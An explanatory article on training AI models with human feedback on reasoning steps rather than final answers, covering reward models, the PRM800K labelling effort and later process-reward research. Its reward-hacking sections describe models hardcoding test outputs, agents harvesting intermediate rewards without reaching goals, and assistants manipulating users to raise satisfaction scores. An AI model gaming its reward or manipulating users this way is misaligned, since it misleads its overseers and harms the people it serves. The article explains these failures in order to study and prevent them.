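# Training AI agents on human feedback about their intermediate steps and internal features

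## What intermediate feedback is and why people want it

Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. People judge what a system does, and training makes the behaviour they approved of more likely. Usually people judge the final output, such as an answer, an essay or a piece of code. Intermediate feedback is feedback on something between the input and that output, such as a line of written reasoning, a step in a plan, the evidence behind a diagnosis, or a pattern of activity inside the network.

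### How people's judgements train a model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, and for many jobs nobody knows how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the rule from people's judgements.

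For a language model this goes roughly as follows. Raters, the people who supply the judgements, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training generates far more responses than people could read, so developers use the picks to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how raters would judge a response that none of them has seen. In the most common design, as explained by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The gap between two scores then fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

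$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and an option that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible.

Developers can then sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N and leaves the model unchanged. They can also train the model with reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward.

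Raters usually look only at whole outputs, though nothing in this recipe requires it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise comparison of outputs "just a very limited way to provide feedback". A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, however long the responses are.

Outcome feedback is feedback on the final result only. Process feedback is feedback on the steps that led to it. For a problem $x$, reasoning steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two rewards as

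$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

where $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, given everything up to that point. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the verdict on each step. In mathematics outcome feedback often needs no rater at all, because a program can compare the answer with a key.

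### What there is to grade

People can grade at least four kinds of intermediate, and some are much easier to read than others.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before or while it reaches its answer. It is in ordinary language, so a rater can read it and judge each line. Each judgment is called a step label.

An agent is a system that acts over many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a code editor, so it leaves more for a rater to look at. An agent that books a trip might draw up a plan, run searches, compare prices and fill in a form. A rater can judge the plan before the agent carries it out, each action as it happens, or the result of each subtask.

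Raters can also give feedback on concepts and evidence. A concept is a named property that people can label, such as "wing colour" in a photograph of a bird or "obstacle ahead" on a road. Developers can build a network that must predict such concepts before anything else, and raters can then correct those predictions. To mark evidence, a rater highlights the words in a document, or the region of an X-ray, that should determine the answer.

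Finally, people can give feedback on the features that a network has learned by itself. A network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activations, called a representation. A feature is a unit or direction in that representation that responds to some property of the input. Some features match a concept that people have a word for, but many do not. To grade a feature, a person would typically look at inputs that activate it strongly, work out what they share, and decide whether that property should influence the output. For example, a person would easily decide that a feature that responds to women's first names should not influence a hiring model's output.

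### One fraction, graded several ways

The differences are easier to see in a school problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. The problem appears in a screenshot of the rating interface in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of step labels by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). Suppose one solver works through the problem correctly and another makes two mistakes.

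| Line | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x | Call the numerator x |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x + 7 |
| 3 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | x / (3x + 7) = 2/5 |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x + 14 |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = −14 |
| 6 | The numerator is 14 | The numerator is 14 |

Outcome feedback gives both solutions full marks, so it trains a model towards "3x + 7" as strongly as towards "3x − 7", and also towards dropping inconvenient minus signs. More problems of the same form won't correct this, because reading "7 less" as "7 more" always flips the sign of the answer, and dropping the minus sign restores the right answer whenever that answer is positive. The error only shows in problems of a different form. For example, if the numerator is x + 2 instead of x, the right value of x is 24, but the flawed method gives 4.

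If the second solver had kept the minus sign and answered −14, outcome feedback would have marked the solution wrong. That would be better, but the mark would apply to the whole solution, including the correct algebra in lines 4 and 5.

A rater who grades steps would mark line 2 as wrong, and the model would learn that the mistake was in translating "7 less than". Lines 3 to 5 follow validly from a false premise, so the labelling instructions have to specify how to grade them. Lightman and colleagues had raters stop at the first wrong line. Under that rule, the rater never reaches the dropped sign in line 6, and the model has to learn about dropped signs from another solution.

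The remaining kinds of feedback would catch the same error in other places. If the solver were an agent that sent its equation to an algebra program, a rater could approve the program's result and reject the equation. A rater who marks evidence would highlight the words "7 less than". If the network had a feature that responds to both "less than" and "more than", a person who noticed this would have found a plausible cause of the error that doesn't appear in the written solution.

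### Locating errors and catching lucky answers

The most practical argument for intermediate feedback is that it shows where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that this matters more on harder problems. Most of a model's attempts at these contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information. An outcome reward model (ORM) has to infer which steps were wrong from many such labels, a difficulty known as credit assignment, whereas step labels give the location of the error directly.

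Intermediate feedback can also catch right answers that a model reached for the wrong reasons, as in the fraction example. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measures how often this happens using trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. One of the paper's models, trained only on final answers, was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and arrived at the correct answer, 12.

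Later work found that such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model-written solutions that people checked step by step, trace error ranged from 3.5% on the easiest of four problem sets to 51.8% on the hardest. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students grade competition solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcomes. The models got 117 of 146 problems right, and the graders found the reasoning sound in about half of those. The graders accepted the reasoning behind none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

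Newer models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a real error. The drop from a half to a sixth doesn't show progress, because Guo and colleagues failed a solution for any logical gap or unjustified conclusion, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims and let omitted proofs pass. The smaller figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 cases.

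Yeadon and colleagues note that a model can get the right answer without a valid argument if it memorised the item, made a lucky guess, or made errors that cancelled out. Memorisation may be the most worrying of these for training. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) traces sudden unexplained jumps in written solutions to models recalling the answer and bypassing the reasoning. It also notes that the problem could arise outside mathematics, for instance when a program passes its tests because the expected outputs are written directly into it.

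### Reward hacking

That program is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, uses the term for both exploiting a learned reward model and tampering with the environment in which a test runs. Older cases come from games. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit early to avoid losing points.

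Exploit rates vary a lot between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that this training increases exploits, but it comes from one pair of models on one benchmark.

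An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction can get more reward by steering its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues explain why grading individual actions could weaken this incentive. If people rate each action on its merits at the time, the action may still shift what users want later, but that shift no longer raises the action's reward, so training does not favour it. The argument holds only if raters judge the action itself. If they wait and rate it by its results, they are giving outcome feedback.

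Process rewards can go wrong too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as easier to hack when badly specified, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate rewards but never achieved the goal. They also mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Grading the steps makes training depend less on the outcome measure and more on whether raters can tell a good step from one that only looks good.

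### Ought's case for supervising process

The best-known general argument for process feedback is *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. The post places machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those built out of steps that people understand, with each step supervised directly, to those optimised as a whole for final results.

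"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" observes that people often trust work without having seen its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood and its modules were familiar. People can trust a literature review on whether iron supplements help a particular person in the same way. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks each for relevance and bias, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. Someone can check each step without knowing the final answer.

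Their example from the other end is MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its parts looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusted all the parts together to maximise reward, so that part need not contain anything a person would recognise as the game. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, and Ought sketches three tasks at several points along the spectrum:

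| Task | Towards outcomes | In between | Towards process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Train the ranking on user ratings | Use the process design, but fit a few weights to user ratings | Split "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions and train a component for each |
| Question answering | Train one network from question to answer | Train the components separately, but learn search queries from how well users rate the answers | Train separate components for queries, extracts and summaries on human examples or feedback |
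| Business advice | Train on later returns | Imitate decisions people made in advance, and use predicted returns to choose between close calls | Imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance |

One argument for process supervision is that it works where there is no outcome to learn from. Nobody can collect thousands of results for a policy whose effects take thirty years, but people can judge the reasoning behind it now. Without some such method, the argument goes, AI will improve quickly at tasks with fast feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and slowly at planning and governance. A second argument is about safety. Any outcome measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system will find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. If people understand what each component does and why it is there, the system has fewer opportunities to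 do this.

The authors were not confident that process-based systems would win out over end-to-end training. End-to-end training can nearly always improve whichever number a developer is tracking, and once it starts, the components lose their separate meanings. They hoped that a system might stay process-based by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts. A reader of the post on the Alignment Forum asked why anyone running such a system would keep that rule under pressure to improve results. The reader suggested that cost would be a better defence, because a general-purpose vision component shared by many robots is cheaper than a new end-to-end network for each.

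In mathematics, at least, there was real pressure to train on outcomes. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B owed much of their success to outcome rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models. One method it covers derives its process reward from outcome labels. But a program can check answers in mathematics, and Ought's first argument was about tasks where that isn't possible, so this history is little evidence for or against that argument.

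### Three conditions

All of these arguments assume that developers can show people the intermediate, that people can judge it, and that it drives the output.

It is easy to show people a written trace but hard to show them a pattern of activations, because somebody has to translate the activations first. According to Metz and colleagues, people need abstraction and filtering to understand what a model is doing, but both make the display represent the model less accurately.

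Judging an intermediate step can take more knowledge than judging the result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A developer can train a system to lay out chips by measuring power consumption and area, without knowing much about layout. Grading individual design decisions would take experts, and even they may not recognise an unfamiliar decision as good.

The third condition, which researchers call faithfulness, is that the written steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. It is the easiest to overlook because a trace can be readable and correct and still have little to do with how the model got its answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its activations and that the written steps need not represent it. When faithfulness is poor, step labels may teach a model to write steps that raters approve of without much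 changing the computation that produces the answer.

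## Collecting human labels on reasoning steps

To train a reward model on reasoning steps, developers need a large dataset of steps that people have marked as right or wrong. The best-known is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built from model-written solutions to MATH, a public set of competition problems. Researchers were still training reward models on it years later. The team described their procedure in detail, including the parts that didn't work, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

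### Getting a model to write in steps

Raters need to know where one step ends and the next begins. The team showed a few examples to a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback, then had it solve MATH problems. They fine-tuned the model on the solutions with correct final answers, only to teach it to put each step on its own line. The fine-tuned model, called the generator, wrote the solutions that the raters labelled.

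Line breaks are a crude way to mark steps. *ProcessBench* collected solutions from twelve models and found that some split their text into short fragments while others put several inferences into one paragraph. The paper used another language model to insert new breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed during the reformatting.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that code is harder to divide into steps because program logic is nested. Labeling every line means judging unfinished structures, while labeling each function loses much of the detail that step labels are supposed to provide. In their view, the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends.

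### Positive, neutral and negative

A rater marks each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and moves the solution forward. A negative step is wrong or unreasonable. The paper defines neutral inconsistently. In the main text, a neutral step is an ambiguous one, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct and easy to check but makes no progress, and any step that is neither positive nor neutral is negative. Many of those poor suggestions would probably be negative under the appendix's definition.

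The published labels look more like those in the appendix. One problem in PRM800K is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The generator's solution has sixteen steps. The rater marked the first two neutral; they contain only the goal and a plan to break both numbers into prime factors. The rater marked the third step negative because it equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and left the other thirteen steps unlabeled. The solution's final answer is 320,000 instead of the correct 40,000.

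OpenAI instructed raters to give a step a negative label if they would need pencil and paper to check it, even if the step was true. A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict both whether a step is correct and whether a person could confirm that quickly. This helps developers who want readable reasoning, but it penalizes correct steps that skip some algebra.

Allowing neutral labels let the team collect the data first and decide later whether a neutral step should count as good or bad.

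Raters saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues worried that a worked solution would bias raters towards one way of solving the problem, but thought the answer alone could help them notice their own misunderstandings. However, a rater who sees that a solution has the wrong final answer also knows that there is a mistake to find in its steps.

On the harder problems in *ProcessBench*, raters with doctoral-level training in mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve one themselves, which made their work slower and worse. *ProcessBench* therefore gave them reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's solution line by line.

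### Stopping at the first wrong step

In the main phase of the project, raters stopped at the first wrong step, which kept their work close to that of judging the whole solution. Without an answer key, a rater deciding whether a solution is right has to read until they find a mistake or reach the end. A rater who finds a mistake already knows where it is, so recording its position takes almost no extra work, whereas judging the later steps would take more.

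Lightman and colleagues made the argument for more complex fields, where they expected there to be no easy way to check answers. It doesn't apply to MATH itself, because a program can check the answers there.

Stopping at the first mistake also made it easier to compare step labels with outcome labels. Both give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake when the solution is incorrect.

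Later work usually gives another reason, which is that it is unclear how to grade steps that rest on a false premise, as in the fraction problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore reduces the label for a solution of $T$ steps to one number $j$, the position of the first wrong step, with $j = T+1$ if there is none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the text up to each step instead of the step alone, so every label after the first error covers text that contains that error.

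This convention suits solutions that never recover from their first error, but newer reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was right in the first set, while in the second the model had made an error and corrected it. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions in each set as correct.

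| Process reward model | No errors | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

At least two of the three learned from automatic labels, so noise in those labels may explain some of the drop.

Yang and colleagues propose labelling the later steps as well. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right. In the fraction problem, a rater following these rules would mark "3x + 7" wrong, along with the algebra that follows from it. If the solver then wrote that "7 less than" calls for a minus sign, the rater would mark that line right.

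They had a language model apply the rules and trained a PRM on the resulting 1.7 million labelled samples. On a 500-problem MATH test, using this PRM to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem gave 81.6% accuracy, against 71.2% with a PRM trained on PRM800K. The new labelling rules may not explain the whole gap, because their PRM was also trained on solutions from the generator used in the test.

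### Why the first phase failed

In phase 1, the generator offered several candidates for the next step rather than a whole solution, and the rater labelled each one. If all were negative, the rater could write a step instead. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives.

This kept solutions on track, and 85.1% of them ended correctly, but it used raters' time inefficiently. Many of the candidates were repetitive. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, and others contained so many bad steps that a person had to keep intervening. Phase 1 yielded about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

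In phase 2 the generator wrote the whole solution in advance, and the rater read down to the first mistake. Raters could still grade a few alternatives to the incorrect step, a practice kept from phase 1. Only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions reached the correct answer, because the team was now deliberately choosing wrong ones. A wrong solution often has several correct steps before its first mistake, and 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, up from 58.6% in phase 1.

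### Screening and checking the raters

Before phase 2, every rater had to label 30 test questions. Researchers had already marked which steps a rater could reasonably call wrong, and only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could join.

Phase 2 ran in ten rounds, and in each round the team randomly mixed 10 to 20 more check problems in with the ordinary ones. They removed raters whose work slipped too far in quality, and used raters' errors to write teaching material about common mistakes.

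The raters produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The team set aside labels from check problems and from solutions that a rater couldn't finish. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution.

Teams that build test sets spend more effort on each solution. For *ProcessBench*, three experts labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached such agreement. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of logical and scientific reasoning, three raters marked the first wrong step and recorded the type and cause of the error. When they disagreed, each rater saw the others' explanations before the labels became final. This team discarded about 15% of solutions. Discarding disputed solutions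 makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than judging real solutions, because it removes the cases that divided experts.

### Showing raters convincing mistakes

Many wrong solutions contain errors that a reward model can already detect, and labelling them improves the model little. In each round of phase 2, the generator wrote many solutions per problem and the current PRM scored them. Raters then labelled the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer. Unless the automatic answer check was mistaken, which happened occasionally, each of these solutions contained at least one wrong step that the PRM had missed. After each round, the team retrained the PRM on all the new labels.

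This selection rarely includes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, however badly the PRM misjudges them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and tested it on *ProcessBench*. On the three harder problem sets, it correctly located the first error in about 37% of the flawed solutions with right answers and about 38% of all flawed solutions. Both rates are low, but the small difference suggests that the PRM is hardly worse at judging the kind of solution that its training data mostly left out.

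Running the whole collection twice, with and without selection, would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues instead estimated the benefit in a simulation, with their finished large PRM standing in for the raters. The models that learned from its labels were much smaller, with about 200 times less computation in pretraining. The simulation went as follows:

1. The team trained a small selector PRM on one solution per problem, and had it score 1,000 solutions to each problem.
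2. They chose a fixed number of solutions per problem. The highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions made up 80% of these. The other 20% were the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong.
3. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on the labels.
4. They repeated this for training sets of different sizes, and did the same with randomly chosen solutions.
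5. They fitted a line to each series of results and compared the slopes.

From the slopes, they estimated that random choice would need about 2.6 times as many labelled solutions as selection to get the same result. The largest training set, with 200 solutions per problem, gave slightly worse results than the trend predicted. The team's best explanation is that choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000 leaves little room to be selective.

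The 2.6-fold saving is measured in labelled solutions, not raters' time. People may take longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, and may miss it more often. A PRM used in place of human raters takes the same time on both, so the saving with human raters could be smaller.

The team also tried retraining the selector repeatedly during the simulation. The process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting models were no better than those from a selector trained once. They still expected some form of retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence. They had retrained the PRM between all ten rounds of the real data collection, so it is unclear whether this helped.

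### Turning labels into a process reward model

The PRM starts as a language model. It reads the problem and the solution, and at the end of each step it predicts the rater's label as a single token. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the raters' labels. Afterwards, the PRM can score every step of a new solution in one pass.

Leaving neutral labels aside, let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct. If the rater found the first mistake at step $j$, training minimises

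$$L = -\log\left[(1-p_j)\prod_{t=1}^{j-1} p_t\right]$$

and if the rater found no mistake, it minimises $-\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$. The expression in the square brackets is the predicted probability that steps 1 to $j-1$ are right and step $j$ is wrong. So although the PRM appears to learn a separate verdict for each step, training on labels that stop at the first mistake amounts to teaching it to predict where that mistake is. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* states the training objective directly in that form.

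If a solution's four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, the chance that its first mistake is in step 3 is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 56%. The chance that it has no mistakes is the product of the four scores, or about 34%.

### Combining step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, developers need to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores. The other common rule is to take the lowest score.

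| Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Twelve steps at 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.98, 0.90, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Both rules rank the first solution last, because one very doubtful step makes either score low. They rank the other two differently. Any doubt about a step lowers the product, so a long solution loses points even when each step looks good, and the four-step solution ranks first. The minimum depends only on the worst step, and it ranks the twelve-step solution first. It also gives the same score to a solution with one step at 0.40 as to one with five such steps.

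Which rule is better depends on whether the scores are accurate probabilities. If each of the twelve steps really has a 3% chance of being wrong, the solution has about a 31% chance of containing a mistake, and the product correctly lowers its score. If the PRM just never gives a sound step more than 0.97, the product lowers the scores of longer solutions without good reason.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, when the PRM had learned from human labels, both rules worked better than using only the last step's score. Using only the last score worked better when the PRM had learned from a common kind of automatic label, which estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step. The last of those estimates already takes the whole solution into account.

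These rules are for ranking finished solutions. If the step scores become rewards in reinforcement learning, the model can change how it writes to raise them. For example, adding up positive step scores would reward the model for writing more steps. Zheng and colleagues describe a method called PURE, whose developers argue that summing encourages reward hacking and use the minimum step score instead.

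### What the labels achieved in 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 500 MATH problems held out of training. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the PRM picked one, and a program checked its final answer. They compared the PRM with an outcome reward model and with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. They also tested with 100 solutions per question on recent US school and competition exams, published after GPT-4's training data was collected.

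| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exam questions (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions it had to choose from. The PRM also came first on the exam questions. This matters because GPT-4 could not have seen those questions, while some MATH problems had probably been in its training data. The individual exams are small, and in calculus the PRM beat majority voting by three questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC competition questions.

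The team pointed out that the two reward models in the MATH comparison had learned from different solutions, which is a flaw. The PRM's training set was biased towards convincing wrong answers, while the ORM's was about ten times as large and drawn at random. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team again used the large PRM in place of human raters and trained several small reward models on identical solutions, varying only the labels. Step labels produced better reward models than outcome labels at every training set size.

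Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels from a program that checked the final answer. The large PRM could reject some solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so part of the ordinary ORM's disadvantage came from labels that counted such solutions as correct.

None of these experiments trained the generator with reinforcement learning. The labels improved only the choice among its solutions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is misleading on this point. It describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and argues that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning in a way that people endorse. That may be true of a model trained on these scores, but the study did not train one. OpenAI also said that it was unknown how far the results would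 carry over to fields other than mathematics.

### Labels and reward models since then

The MATH scores are now mainly of historical interest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter open model scored 87.1% on MATH by majority vote over just eight solutions.

PRM800K did not help much in choosing among that newer model's solutions. Across seven sets of problems, a PRM trained on it averaged 64.9% when picking one of eight solutions, while majority voting averaged 66.2%. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the reward model was far smaller, the solutions came from a different generator, and the PRM had only eight solutions to choose from instead of 1,860. But it shows that a good set of step labels won't necessarily help select a new model's answers.

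The human labels did better on a different task, finding mistakes. *ProcessBench* scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, higher than the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on either of two kinds of automatic label alone. When they combined the two kinds, a model of the same size scored 73.5. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which they only prompted to look for errors, scored 87.9.

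Few teams have repeated OpenAI's labeling effort at a similar scale. Zheng and colleagues sort PRM projects by the source of their labels and list only PRM800K under human annotation. They list fifteen projects under automated supervision and nine under a mixture, in which people typically label or check a small part of the data and software extends it. They still rate human labels highest for fidelity, and describe them as seed data and a benchmark for automated methods.

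Some projects now have people check labels proposed by a machine. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set of medical reasoning, physicians reviewed a system's reasoning and accepted or corrected its proposed error labels. A second physician then checked the first's work. In a subset that two physicians reviewed independently, they agreed on about 85% of the step labels. Some of that agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions, since both started from the same machine proposals.

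The reward models have also changed. In 2023, PRMs scored each step directly, a design that Zheng and colleagues call discriminative. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then gives a verdict, and developers often derive the score from the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no". People who disagree with the verdict can inspect the written critique, whereas a discriminative PRM gives them only a score. An implicit PRM needs no step labels, because it infers step scores from weaker signals such as whether the final answer was right.

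## Choosing between grading steps and grading answers

Step labels take people hours of careful reading, but they are worth paying for if grading answers alone can't teach the model what the developer wants. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind suggested, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere. An answer key is a complete measure for someone who only needs the number, but not for a tutor whose pupils have to follow the working.

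### DeepMind's comparison on school maths

The rule came out of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that comes with worked solutions.

The team gave process feedback in two ways, by training the model to imitate the worked solutions and by collecting step labels. Raters saw a problem, its worked solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After dropping ambiguous problems and the work of raters who often disagreed with others, the team had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

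For outcome feedback, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, then trained to imitate those with the right final answer. The team repeated this for several rounds, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In other runs, the model imitated outputs selected by a reward model. The ORM selected the best of 96 whole solutions, while the PRM selected the best of 96 candidates for each step before the model wrote the next one.

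To measure trace error, two raters checked 200 solutions from each model, all with correct answers. The low end of each range below includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, while the high end includes those in which at least one did.

| Starting point | Reward in reinforcement learning | Final choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
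| Five examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Worked solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples | Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Worked solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Worked solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Worked solutions | Right answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
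| Worked solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Worked solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The two kinds of feedback produced nearly the same final-answer error, 23.5% against 22.3% with majority voting and 16.6% against 14.8% when an ORM chose the final answer. Outcome feedback used one to four tokens of supervision per problem, while the worked solutions supplied hundreds.

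Trace error differed much more. Uesato and colleagues report a best result of 12.4% for reinforcement learning directly on right answers, compared with 5.5% with an ORM as the reward and 3.8% with a PRM. But the 12.4% and 3.8% models also started differently. Among models that started from five examples, replacing right answers with an ORM as the reward cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Among models that had first imitated worked solutions, the choice of reward made little difference, and the model trained on right answers had a trace error of 3.7%. The worked solutions, which are also a form of process feedback, seem to account for much of the gap between 12.4% and 3.8%.

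The raters also disagreed a lot. For the model with a 12.4% trace error, both raters found a mistake in 2.1% of solutions, but at least one did in 22.8%. These ranges are too wide to rank the models with trace errors between 3.4% and 5.5%.

Models with sounder reasoning also benefited more from skipping problems. When Uesato and colleagues let a model skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for models that had imitated worked solutions and about threefold for the model trained on right answers. They suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when correct steps and correct answers occur together, but they didn't test this explanation.

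### How an outcome model learns to judge steps

The ORM was trained on labels that marked every step of a solution as wrong if the final answer was wrong, even the correct steps. Yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and matched labels of the kind it was trained on only 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the network than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. *AutoPSV* (2024) adds a second possible explanation by proving that an ideally trained ORM's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there. A serious mistake lowers that chance, so the score should drop at about the point where a rater would object. This would explain why using an ORM as the reward reduced trace error so much without any step labels.

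Grading answers only works if mistakes usually lead to wrong answers. That assumption was fair for GSM8K but is weaker for competition problems, where around half of the correct answers can come from faulty reasoning. Outside mathematics, it may fail altogether. If manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on satisfaction will learn to give manipulation a high score.

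### Does the amount of labelling explain OpenAI's result?

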